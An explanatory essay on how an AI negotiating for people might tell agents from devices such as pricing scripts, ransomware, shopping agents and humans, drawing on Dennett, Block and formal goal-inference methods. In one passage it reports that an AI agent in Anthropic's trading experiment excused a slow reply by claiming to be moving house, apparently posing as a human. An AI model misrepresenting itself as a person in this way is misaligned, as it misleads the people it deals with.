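# How an AI can decide whether an unknown counterpart is an agent worth negotiating with

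## What has to be decided about an unknown counterpart?

An AI acting for a person or a company will sometimes meet a counterpart without knowing whether it is a simple program, another AI or a human. Before deciding whether to negotiate, the AI has to work out whether the counterpart has goals, whether any message or offer would change its behavior, and whether the two could reach an agreement that holds. Philosophers of mind, psychologists, game theorists and computer security researchers have each worked on parts of the problem.

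A small shop sells posters on an online marketplace and leaves its prices to an AI. The AI lists a poster at £10, and within a minute a rival offers the same poster at £9.99. The AI cuts its price to £9.50 and the rival goes to £9.49. The rival keeps undercutting the AI by a penny until it reaches £6, and goes no lower. Given this price history, the rival could be a person who wants the shop out of the market but would agree to a truce, another AI with instructions to win every sale, or a few lines of code that subtract a penny from the lowest price on the page, down to a floor that somebody set months ago and forgot.

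An AI that buys things faces the same uncertainty when a website turns it away. Some retailers block agents on purpose. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026), Amazon blocks outside shopping agents, while other retailers set different limits. But OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), which announces a payment system for AI shoppers, asks websites to make sure they are not blocking agents inadvertently. So a refusal may be a policy that the right person might change if given a good reason, or it may come from a filter that is blocking agents without its owner's knowledge. The problem is harder for an AI that guards a company's network, because the attacker may be a program repeating itself or a person watching the results.

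AIs now often have to make this judgement because they have begun to act for people on the open internet, where they meet scripts, human users and other AIs. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear reported in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, written for the network company Cloudflare, that more than 50% of internet traffic is now non-human. Cloudflare's chief executive had not expected that before the end of 2027 (Fortune, 2026). The figure covers all bots, though, and most bots cannot negotiate. The security firm Human Security found that traffic from AI agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year, but it is still a tiny percentage of the total, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, a summary of the firm's study. An AI on the open internet should therefore expect to meet many simple programs and a smaller but growing number of systems that can negotiate.

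### Goals, signals and deals

A system counts as an agent here if the best explanation of its behaviour is that it pursues goals in light of what it has observed, and as a device if a direct rule from inputs to outputs explains the behaviour better. Many systems fall in between. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a matter of degree along seven dimensions: representing the environment, having goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning, and doing all this without outside control. On their account, a motion-sensitive light switch has almost no agency, while a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks the floor for dust has a little.

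"AI agent" usually means software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as filling in an order form. Such software may not be an agent in the sense just given, so each case has to be judged separately.

Knowing that a counterpart has a goal helps to predict it, because it will probably try another route to the goal if one closes. But a counterpart can have a goal and still be impossible to bargain with. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess by playing against itself, and it is hard to describe its play without mentioning that it is trying to win. Nobody can pay it to lose. The program takes in board positions, so it cannot receive an offer of money, and even if an engineer added a way to receive one, money would not affect its estimates of who is winning. Chai and Railton's list allows for such systems. Its seven dimensions do not include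 communication with other agents or joint planning, which Chai and Railton count as additional capacities of more sophisticated agents.

The chess program has no channel for signals. A signal is anything one party does so that the other will notice it and act differently, such as sending a message, offering payment, or deliberately holding a price steady. It reaches the counterpart if the counterpart's behaviour depends on it. An opponent's move changes what AlphaZero plays next, but only by changing the position. The program would respond to the same position in the same way whatever the opponent meant by the move.

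A vending machine is the opposite case. It wants nothing, but it responds reliably to a coin and the press of a button, and only to the signals its makers provided for. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1970), an English case about the conditions on a car-park ticket, Lord Denning remarked that a customer may protest to the ticket machine or swear at it, but "it will remain unmoved" (the judgment is on BAILII, a free online library of British and Irish law). It is therefore more useful to know which signals affect a counterpart than whether any do.

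Denning also reasoned that the proprietor made the offer by holding the machine out as ready to take money, and that the customer accepted it by putting the money in. The contract was therefore between the proprietor and the customer, and the machine was not a party to it. The machine repeats one exchange on terms its owner chose, so a customer who wants other terms has to find the owner.

In a deal, each side does something it would not otherwise do, on condition that the other side does its part. Making a deal and keeping it can require quite different things. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which AI agents bought and sold for 69 of the company's employees. The agents wrote listings, negotiated in ordinary English with no set protocol, and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, without asking the employees for approval. This is good evidence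 that AI agents can make deals, but much weaker evidence that they can keep them, because people carried out the exchanges. Those people were also colleagues, and Anthropic had promised in advance that the exchanges would really happen. Two AI agents that meet as strangers have none of these safeguards.

An AI agent may also be able to negotiate but lack the authority to commit. With OpenAI's wallet, the user has to approve each purchase with a check such as a fingerprint or face scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). A merchant's system could settle every detail with such an agent and still have no sale until the user approves it.

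### Four counterparts

Most of the difficulties show up in four kinds of counterpart: a pricing script, self-spreading malware that displays a ransom note, an AI agent that buys for a customer, and a person at a keyboard.

A script is a program that follows fixed rules and does not interpret what it is told. Pricing scripts are common, partly because they cost little or nothing. Amazon, for example, gives sellers on its professional plan a free tool called Automate Pricing. The seller picks a rule, such as pricing below, at or just above the lowest offer in the store, and sets a minimum price and optionally a maximum. The tool then adjusts the price in near real time, and the seller can pause it or change the rule at any time. One rule ignores competitors and lowers the price when stock is not selling, so a rival's price cut may not be a response to anything the poster shop did.

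A script of this kind can also look more cooperative than it is. Suppose the shop's AI stops cutting its price and raises it to £12. If no other seller is cheaper and the rival has set no maximum, a script that stays a penny under the lowest offer will raise its price to £11.99. The AI might take this for a truce, but the script is still just subtracting a penny, and it will go back to £9.49 as soon as the shop's price returns to £9.50.

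The malware copies itself from computer to computer, locks the files it finds and displays a note offering to return them for a set sum sent to a given address. Somebody wrote the note before the program reached the victim, and the program does not read replies. Whether the victim can make a deal depends on facts they can't learn from the note, such as whether anyone still watches the payment address and can unlock the files.

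An AI agent that buys for a customer reads replies and can answer a question or improve an offer, but its goals come from outside. Chai and Railton observe that, for now, the people who operate such systems mostly specify the goals and leave the systems to work out the sub-goals and the plan. The agent may also get those goals wrong. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that Visa had 22 personal AI agents shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and only 57% of the trips produced a purchase or suggestion that suited the shopper. A seller who makes a deal with such an agent may have sold something the customer never wanted and will send back.

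The person at a keyboard is in principle the easiest of the four to bargain with, because people want things, understand offers and can make promises. But the person may be a clerk with no power to change the terms, or may not be reading the messages. It is also not always obvious whether the counterpart is a person. One of the AI agents in Anthropic's market excused a slow reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects the model was playing the part of a human chatting online.

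| Counterpart | Does it have goals? | Can a signal change what it does? | Could it make and keep a deal? | Who stands behind it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing script | No; a rule turns other prices or sales figures into its own price | Often a price can; words cannot | No | The seller who set the rule |
| Malware with a ransom note | No, though its author had some | A reply to the note cannot | No | An operator, if one is still active |
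| AI agent buying for a customer | Usually, and the customer supplies them | Yes, in ordinary language | It can often make one; keeping it may depend on the customer | The customer |
| Person at a keyboard | Yes | Yes, if they are reading | Usually, within their authority | Often an employer or client |

The entries describe typical cases. If a seller connected a language model to a pricing tool, the entries in the first row would change, even though the listing would look the same.

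### Dealing with the principal

The last column of the table matters because a counterpart that cannot negotiate may act on behalf of a person or organisation that can, called its principal. The two sides can then reach an agreement without involving the machine, and somebody changes the rule the machine follows.

Two poster sellers, Trod and GB eye, did this on Amazon's UK site. *Amazon Marketplace online sellers fined £160k for price-fixing*, published by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, describes the case. Trod was unhappy that GB eye kept undercutting it. It emailed GB eye, argued that the price war was hurting GB eye's own profits, and proposed that they make things work in everyone's interest. The firms agreed not to undercut each other, except where a third seller was cheaper than both. Each used automatic repricing software to carry out the agreement, and they stayed in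 touch to sort out problems with the software.

Neither program could have taken part in that conversation, and the programs put the result into effect once the owners had finished talking. But Trod had an advantage that an AI on the open internet will often lack. It knew exactly whom to write to, because GB eye was also its supplier, and GB eye had a reason to listen to one of its largest online retail customers.

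The agreement was also an illegal cartel. Trod accepted a fine of £163,371, while GB eye avoided one by reporting the arrangement. The CMA tells sellers not to discuss their pricing strategies or intentions with competitors. Even if the AI in the poster shop correctly judged that its rival was a script whose owner would welcome a truce, it still should not send the email.

Publishers have found a lawful use for the same approach. A crawler, a program that goes from page to page copying what it finds, cannot discuss a licence, but the AI company that runs it can. Weiss and colleagues describe publishers who blocked crawlers, then used the record of repeated attempts to get in to show the companies how much they wanted the material. They count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. Cloudflare credits its blocking tools with much of this, a claim to treat with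 some caution because it sells those tools and the count starts well before it made blocking the default for new sites in 2025. Even if the tools mattered less than Cloudflare claims, the crawlers' behaviour was useful to publishers in negotiating with the companies that ran them.

Sometimes an agent needs only an answer from the principal. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how ready merchants' websites are for AI buyers, describes an agent with a fixed budget and instructions to book three nights at a resort. The rate page gave a nightly price, including a mandatory charge, but no information about tax. The agent read the whole page and still could not tell whether the stay fitted the budget, though somebody at the resort presumably knew the tax.

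Reaching the principal can be difficult. Many programs carry no name, and a name may not reveal much about what the owner wants. For example, more than a third of the crawler activity on Cloudflare's network comes from bots that mix search, AI training and other uses, so a site owner cannot tell which of these a given visit serves. Principals also act more slowly than their software. A pricing script can change a price many times before its owner reads an email, and an AI that defends a network has to decide what to do about the malware long before anyone at the payment address replies, if anyone does.

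## Does a system really have goals, or do observers only find it useful to say so?

The poster shop could explain its rival's prices by a goal, such as winning every sale, or by a fixed rule, and both explanations fit the price history. Philosophers disagree about whether any further fact makes one of them true, and some machine learning researchers have tried to state the question mathematically. Only part of this dispute matters to an AI deciding whether to negotiate.

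### Dennett's three stances

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three strategies for predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works out what the thing is made of and applies the laws of physics, as a cook does roughly when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the materials and assumes the thing will do what its makers intended. Most people can predict when an alarm clock will ring this way, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If somebody fills the clock with liquid helium, the design stance stops working and only physics will help.

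An observer who takes the intentional stance treats a thing as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. This works well for a chess computer. Its opponent can predict that it won't take a knight if it would later lose a rook as a result, without knowing anything about the program. The opponent often can't predict the exact move this way, but can narrow the many legal moves down to perhaps half a dozen.

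Dennett took the same stance towards a thermostat, which turns off the boiler once it "believes" the room is warm enough. He admitted that this credits the thermostat with too much, since it has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. But an engineer could give it more ways to learn about the room, such as a camera that can spot people shivering, and more to do, such as buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. As these connections build up, it gets harder to imagine the system doing any other job, and more natural to say that its internal states are about this particular room. Dennett saw no moment when real beliefs suddenly appear.

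Dennett considered whether anything can have beliefs if a thermostat can. His test case was a lectern, which could be described as believing it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but everybody knew that already. Dennett reserved the term "intentional system" for things whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in quantity, and he held that having beliefs is nothing more than being such a system.

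Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, set a more specific condition, that a goal should show what different behaviours have in common. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to different things it senses. A physiological description is unlikely to show what these behaviours share, but calling them "food-seeking" does. The shop's rival has only ever undercut by a penny, so talk of its goals adds little. If it also offered free delivery and bought advertising whenever undercutting failed, a single goal would explain three otherwise unrelated behaviours.

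### Can a stance pick out something real?

An engineer who understands a thermostat doesn't need to mention beliefs. Dennett imagined Martians who understood people equally well and could predict the stock market from the movements of particles. He thought they could predict the exact finger movements of a broker phoning in an order for 500 shares of General Motors and still overlook a real pattern, which is that countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. Observers are free to take the intentional stance or not, he argued, but its success or failure is "perfectly objective".

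*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) made this more exact with an idea from information theory. A picture made of 900 dots, each black or white, can be sent by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black bars with some stray dots, it takes fewer bits to send the rule (ten black, ten white, and so on) with a list of exceptions. A random picture has no such shorter description. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if nobody ever finds that description.

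He applied this to a chess player built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off at each step depending on how many of their eight neighbours are on. Such a machine is possible in principle and would need roughly ten trillion cells. An observer could predict it perfectly by applying the rule to every cell for hundreds of thousands of steps, or could just work out White's best move. The second method takes far less work, but it will sometimes be wrong because the program may play badly or stray cells may break the machine.

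The same behaviour may contain more than one real pattern. Dennett imagined two people, Brown and Jones, who attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to a third, Ella. Both predict her actions well enough to get rich by betting on them, though both expect to lose some bets. Even after years of this, they could predict different choices in one of the most important decisions of her life, and whoever was wrong could count it among the errors they had always expected. Dennett thought that in some such cases no deeper fact would show which of them had found Ella's real beliefs.

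### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, published the same year as *True Believers*, the philosopher Ned Block argued that a system's behaviour can't show whether it is intelligent. He imagined a machine whose programmers have stored every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with it and replies with the next line. When the person answers, it finds one that starts with all three lines and replies with the fourth. The person couldn't tell it from an intelligent partner, yet the machine never works anything out. If the stored conversations were negotiations, it would haggle skilfully without wanting anything.

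Block concluded that two systems could behave identically in every possible circumstance while only one of them was intelligent. This is a serious problem for Dennett, because the intentional stance would predict both equally well.

*True Believers* partly answers Block, although it doesn't mention him. When engineers give a system ten percent more inputs or words to handle, its internal complexity tends to grow by orders of magnitude. Suppose the other party could say any of 1,000 things at each turn. A table with a reply to every possible exchange would need a thousand entries for one turn, a million for two, and 10<sup>81</sup> for 27, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Brains are small and fast, so they must do something cleverer than look up answers. On this view, anything that kept up a long and varied exchange as well as a person does would need a compact, flexible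 internal organisation, so its behaviour would be good evidence of it.

This shows that nobody could build the table. Block could agree and still hold that the table, if it existed, would have no thoughts. Dennett's definition implies that the table would have beliefs, which is hard to accept.

The argument from size also fails when exchanges are short. A shop's chatbot can easily store answers to the fifty questions customers ask most often, including a polite refusal to lower the price. A customer who asks only for a discount can't tell whether the system considered the request or just returned a stored reply.

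### As-if agents

Dennett did not give an exact procedure for checking whether a set of beliefs and desires fits a system. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, provide one that uses only behaviour. They call their approach "as-if" because it leaves open whether a system that behaves as if it were an agent really is one.

They begin with the system's policy, π, which gives the probability of each action after any sequence of inputs. The policy covers what the system would do in every situation, including those that never come up. The observer then invents an imaginary world, ε, that takes in the system's actions and sends inputs back. At each step this world also produces a signal for success or failure, which the system can't see. The policy is optimal for the world if, for every other policy π′,

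P(success at least once | π, ε) ≥ P(success at least once | π′, ε).

When this holds, the observer can consistently say that the system believes it is in that world and is trying to achieve that success.

The test is far too easy to pass. Every policy is optimal in a world where success is impossible, so every system passes. McGregor and colleagues prove that every deterministic system also passes a seemingly stricter test, which requires a world for which the system's policy is the only optimal one. The observer only has to imagine a world in which any departure from what the system actually does makes success impossible. For example, the observer could describe the pricing script as a seller that believes it must undercut by exactly a penny or permanently lose any chance of success.

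An AI can't separate agents from devices by asking whether some goal fits the behaviour, because some goal always will. It needs a way to rank the interpretations, which McGregor and colleagues say they don't yet have. It could compare how probable the behaviour would be from an agent and from a device. Millhouse (2021) suggests another method, measuring how short a program could translate the physical system into the proposed pattern. An interpretation that has to spell out each case separately would rank low because it would need a long program.

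The framework is more informative about how the attributed beliefs can change. Suppose an AI agent's only goal is to get one concert ticket, and it can't see whether its order went through. It should act as though the order failed, because its next step matters only if it did. McGregor and colleagues show that, for a system with no limits on memory or reasoning, the observer can always update the beliefs this way, by applying Bayes' rule (the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence) and assuming that the system hasn't succeeded yet. An agent that keeps trying after it has succeeded may therefore be rational.

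### Beliefs that a mechanism has to keep consistent

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, start from the inside of the system. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which someone chooses actions to earn rewards without seeing the full state of the world. The observer picks such a problem and proposes a translation from each internal state of the system to a belief, meaning a set of probabilities for the hidden state of the world. The translation has to pass two checks:

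- When an input moves the system to a new internal state, that state must translate into the belief that Bayes' rule requires.
- In every internal state, the system must take the action that is best given the corresponding belief.

The worked example is a machine whose internal state is a single number between 0 and 1, which the observer reads as the probability that the hidden state is 1 rather than 2. A value of 0 means certainty that the state is 2, and at that value the machine takes action 1. In the chosen problem, this action makes the two hidden states equally likely. The machine then receives input 1 with probability 1/5 in state 1 and 3/5 in state 2. If input 1 arrives, Bayes' rule puts the probability of state 1 at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 0.25, and the machine's own formula moves its number from 0 to exactly 0.25. The machine takes action 1 when the number is below 0.1188 and action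 2 otherwise. An earlier mathematical result shows that this is the best policy, and the machine passes both checks.

This test is much more demanding than asking whether some goal fits the behaviour, because the beliefs have to match what happens inside the system at each step. But it doesn't require the beliefs to be true. An AI that starts out certain that every seller is a script could pass, because Bayes' rule never changes a belief held with certainty. That AI would never try to negotiate with anyone.

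The test is also hard to use on an unknown counterpart. The observer has to know the system's internal workings, which Biehl and Virgo admit is a strong assumption. The system must follow Bayes' rule exactly, so the test excludes systems that only approximate it, as people presumably do.

### Does agency depend on who is looking?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that nobody can say whether a system is an agent without first making some choices, which together they call a reference frame. They build on a common definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts what it does to what it senses. Each part requires a choice. The boundary of a person holding a stick may or may not include the stick. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the observer includes in a causal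 model. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, so the observer has to decide which goals are meaningful. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. They are right that the choices are needed, but that doesn't make every answer equally good. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but people who agree on the frame can measure the same speed.

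A negotiator's purpose determines much of the frame for judging whether a counterpart is an agent. The negotiator should draw the counterpart's boundary around whatever could accept an offer and carry it out. The poster shop's rival might be a device if the boundary includes only the pricing script, but a slow yet capable agent if it also includes the seller who can change the rule.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In some of their examples, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. If the maze contains no cheese, the mouse does no better than one wandering at random, so a test based on success can't tell them apart. Even a mouse that runs straight to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat. This matters in bargaining because a seller who wants cash this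 week and one who wants a good price may behave the same way until somebody offers a good price payable next month.

Rajcic and Søgaard also tested whether goals show up inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance, which they take as a sign that networks don't store goals in any standard form. But the experiment is weak evidence about a system that plans, because the tasks were simple sorting problems with artificial data, and a method that fails on raw weights might succeed on the network's activity while it runs.

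Much of their conclusion is also compatible with Dennett's view. They say that a measure of goal-directedness shows how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system alone. Dennett would add that how well the model fits is itself a fact, which observers can get wrong.

### The demand for evidence from inside

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) reject the idea that agency depends on a frame of reference, because agency would then belong to the observer's perspective and not to the system. They also think behaviour is a poor guide to agency, because the best poker player at the table can lose through bad luck, and systems that perform equally well can work in very different ways.

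They propose sorting systems by how they process information. A Class I system reacts to its current input and has no memory. A Class II system has a memory, so its response depends on past inputs, but it always combines them by the same rule. In a Class III system the rule itself changes as a result of what the system has done. In their notation, the system turns input I into response R by a rule T, and after each response a further rule G produces a new T:

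R<sub>t</sub> = T<sub>t</sub>[I<sub>t</sub>] + noise, and T<sub>t+1</sub> = G(T<sub>t</sub>, R<sub>t</sub>).

Kagan and colleagues claim that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all are. They simulated one example of each class: a thermostat switch, a memristor (an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages applied to it earlier) and a memristor that also adjusts its own sensitivity. Under a regular input, the plain memristor's response kept tracing the same loop, while the self-adjusting one's loop slowly drifted.

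The classes are harder to apply than they look. Kagan and colleagues put ordinary on/off thermostats in Class I but "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although bang-bang control means switching something fully on or off. They also detect memory and adaptation in their simulations by comparing inputs with outputs over time, so much of their evidence about mechanism comes from behaviour under controlled conditions.

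The classes don't help much in finding a bargaining partner either. The self-adjusting memristor meets the condition, but nobody can make a deal with it. A language model whose weights no longer change applies a fixed rule to the conversation so far, which looks like Class II, yet the language-model agents in Anthropic's market could make deals.

### When is prediction enough?

To choose a move, an AI needs to forecast how the counterpart would respond to each option. If two descriptions of the counterpart always give the same forecasts, it doesn't matter which is true. Even Block's table would be a good trading partner if it behaved like a reliable person in every situation, because it would accept the same offers and keep the same promises. This is a strong argument that the AI doesn't need to settle whether the counterpart really has beliefs.

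But the argument assumes that the AI can predict what the counterpart would do in every situation. McGregor and colleagues give their observer the counterpart's whole policy, whereas a negotiator has only a record of what the counterpart did under past conditions, and a deal changes those conditions.

Suppose a café's AI has ordered coffee from a supplier's system forty times, paying on delivery, and the coffee has always come on time. The supplier may want to keep the café as a customer for years. It may care only about the next payment, and deliver to get it. Or a script may send a van whenever an order form arrives, with nobody monitoring it. All three explanations predict that order forty-one will be on time.

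Now the café's AI offers to pay for a whole year in advance in return for a discount. A supplier that wants to keep the café's business will probably take the money and keep delivering. One that cares only about the next payment may take the money and stop. If the supplier is just a script, it won't be able to interpret the offer. The AI can't use the forty punctual deliveries to predict which of these will happen, because each time the supplier still had a payment to collect. As with Brown and Jones, the three explanations have equally good records but lead to different predictions about the decision that matters most.

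Forecasts can also fail because the counterpart is making forecasts of its own. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice competing for the same cheese, each watching the other. If one mouse turns away, its competitor has to judge whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The competitor will misjudge this if it assumes its own choices can't influence the other mouse. Modelling the influence in both directions is possible, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

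Evidence about how a counterpart works helps an AI predict which patterns in its behavior will continue after a deal. If the supplier's technical documentation shows that the ordering system reads only a quantity and an address, the café's AI knows that the system won't read its offer. If the AI learns instead that a sales manager reads such offers and earns a bonus on repeat business, it has some reason to expect that deliveries would continue.

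Often the AI has no such evidence and has to rely on behaviour. The variety of the record then matters more than its length. If the café had twice paid early by mistake and the coffee had still arrived, the AI would learn more about the prepayment deal from those two orders than from the other thirty-eight, although a year's money is a bigger temptation than the price of one order.

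## Can goals be inferred by watching behaviour?

People often infer goals from behaviour. If a woman walking down the street turns round and runs back, an onlooker may guess that she has forgotten something. Psychologists and machine learning researchers have turned this kind of guess into calculations that an AI could run on a record of a counterpart's behaviour. These calculations can distinguish some agents from some devices, but their results depend heavily on which explanations the observer considers.

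### Working back from actions to a goal

A planner starts with a goal and works out what to do. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, reversed this. Their observer considers each possible goal, works out how somebody with that goal would probably act, and favours the goals that make the observed actions likely. Bayes' rule also takes account of how plausible each goal was to begin with:

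P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment).

To calculate the first term on the right, the observer needs a model of how agents plan. Baker and colleagues used simple mazes in which every step carries a penalty until the traveller reaches its goal, so the best plan is the shortest path. Travellers don't always follow it, because they choose each move with probability proportional to e<sup>βV</sup>, where V is the expected value of the move and β sets how reliably they pick the best one.

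Sixteen people watched animated dots move through these mazes and rated how likely each of three marked places was to be the dot's goal. They gave two places similar ratings while the dot's path led equally well towards both, and became confident once it turned towards one. The calculation matched these ratings closely, especially when it allowed a dot to change its goal on the way.

Another experiment tested detours. Someone who goes a few blocks out of their way may just be wandering, but if they pass the same shop whether they start from the office or the doctor's, they probably mean to go there. After seeing example paths, 23 people predicted how a dot would move from a new starting point. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with a version of the calculation that allowed for a stop on the way, but −0.03 with a version that assumed one fixed destination, because that version always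 predicted the most direct path. An observer could explain any path by adding enough stops, so the calculation gives complicated goals a lower starting probability.

All of this assumes that the dot is an agent. Baker and colleagues told their participants that the dots were intelligent aliens, and built the same assumption into the calculation. If an observer applied the calculation to a leaf blowing across a car park, it would still produce a most likely goal, even though the leaf has none.

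Newer methods make similar assumptions. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) trains a model to infer a simulated traveller's desires, beliefs and destination from its route. The method assumes that the traveller has desires and beliefs and takes a nearly shortest path. According to the paper, a traveller choosing routes to mislead would break the link between route and goal. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) uses block-stacking puzzles to test whether language models can recognise goals without special training. When the recorded moves broke the puzzle's rules, one model gave all 21 candidate goals the same probability, though another found the right goal despite such a violation.

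### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, added the missing alternative. Their observer considers a collection of devices, each with its own rule, and a collection of agents, each of which pursues its own goal more or less reliably. The observer then averages over each collection to find how probable it makes the recorded behaviour:

M<sub>d</sub> = Σ w<sub>d</sub> P(outputs | inputs, device d)

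M<sub>g</sub> = Σ w<sub>g</sub> P(outputs | inputs, agent g)

The weights w are starting probabilities, which add up to 1 within each collection. If the observer begins by thinking an agent and a device equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M<sub>g</sub> / (M<sub>d</sub> + M<sub>g</sub>).

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chose its next move based only on what was in the cell ahead and which way it had last moved, which still allows more than 10<sup>14</sup> different rules. An agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons. At each step it took a best move towards that balloon with probability 1 − ε, and some other move otherwise. The observer averaged over different values of ε, so an agent that made mistakes could still be recognised as one.

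The table gives their results as negative log-likelihoods, −ln M<sub>d</sub> and −ln M<sub>g</sub>. A lower number means a better prediction, and each difference of 1 multiplies the odds by e (about 2.7).

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Odds, starting from even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Nearly 300 million to 1 for a device |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Over 100 billion to 1 for a device |
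| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | About 944 to 1 for an agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | About 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | About 12 to 1 for a device |

For the straight path, the gap is 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85, and e<sup>6.85</sup> is about 944. If the odds were even to begin with, the probability that the triangle is an agent is now 944/945, or 99.9%. The clumsy 66-step path is even stronger evidence, because few simple rules would have got the triangle to a balloon that was so hard to reach.

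Even starting odds are generous, however. If only 1% of the systems an AI meets are agents, the odds start at 1 to 99. Seeing the straight path raises them to 944 to 99, which is a probability of about 90% that the system is an agent. If only one system in a thousand is an agent, the same path leaves the probability slightly below a half. An AI on the open internet meets far more simple programs than agents, so it needs longer or more informative records than the even-odds figures suggest.

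In the poster shop's price war, a longer record wouldn't help, because a script that undercuts by a penny sets the same prices as a seller who wants the highest price that is still the cheapest. Each further one-penny cut multiplies M<sub>d</sub> and M<sub>g</sub> by the same amount, so the odds stay where they started.

### How the list of explanations changes the answer

In one of Orseau and colleagues' runs, the triangle headed for one balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to another. The device score was 64.49, where lower is better. When the observer considered agents that may switch goals, the agent score was 30.30, which gives odds of about 700 trillion to 1 for an agent. When it considered only agents that keep the same goal, the agent score for the same path was 92.14, and the odds were about a trillion to 1 for a device. An AI negotiating with a shopping agent could also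 mistake it for a device if the customer changed their mind halfway through and the AI hadn't allowed for that.

The strength of the evidence for an agent also depends on how many goals the observer considers possible. With four equally likely balloons, each starts with a probability of 1/4. If the observer had considered 4,000 equally likely goals, and only one fitted the straight path, the agent score would have risen by ln 1,000, or 6.91, to 18.22. This is slightly above the device score of 18.16, so the evidence for an agent would have disappeared. An observer who has little idea what a counterpart might want therefore needs more evidence to conclude that it has a goal.

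The calculation gives a 92% probability that the random path came from a device, although the triangle followed no rule, because the observer left out the true explanation. Assigning each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 would have scored 100 × ln 4, or 138.63, which is better than either collection's score. An observer who had included pure chance among the explanations would have favoured it over a device by about 20 to 1.

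Orseau and colleagues found a problem with treating every rule that a computer could follow as a possible device and giving shorter programs more weight. One of those programs can take a description of any agent and compute what that agent would do, so every agent is also a device with a slightly longer description. Because the extra length is fixed, it limits how far any amount of behaviour can move the odds towards an agent. They suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. But then almost everything may look like an agent, so the goals need an extra penalty as well. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) notes that the method also assumes the observer already has well-defined classes of agents and non-agents.

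### How much does a goal help with prediction?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better an observer can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it has a certain goal than by guessing at random. MEG does not use the comparison with devices.

The observer starts with a utility function U, which gives each outcome a score. A system pursuing U could be skilled or hopeless, so the observer considers every average score it could achieve. For each one, they find the policy that achieves this average while otherwise being as random as possible. These policies assume nothing about the system except its goal and how well it does. The observer then picks whichever of them, π*, best predicts the system's actual policy π:

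MEG<sub>U</sub>(π) = max<sub>π*</sub> E<sub>π</sub> [ Σ ( ln π*(decision | what the system observes) − ln(1/n) ) ],

where the sum covers all the system's decisions and n is the number of options in each.

Suppose a mouse can see whether some cheese is on its left or its right, and runs towards it 80% of the time. U is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best-fitting policy also runs to the cheese with probability 0.8, and the average log-probability it assigns to the mouse's choices is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always runs to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that ignores the cheese scores 0.

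Doubling all the utilities doesn't change MEG. MEG is zero for any goal that the system can't affect, so a weathervane scores zero for the goal of making the wind blow from the north. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese predicts its behaviour just as well.

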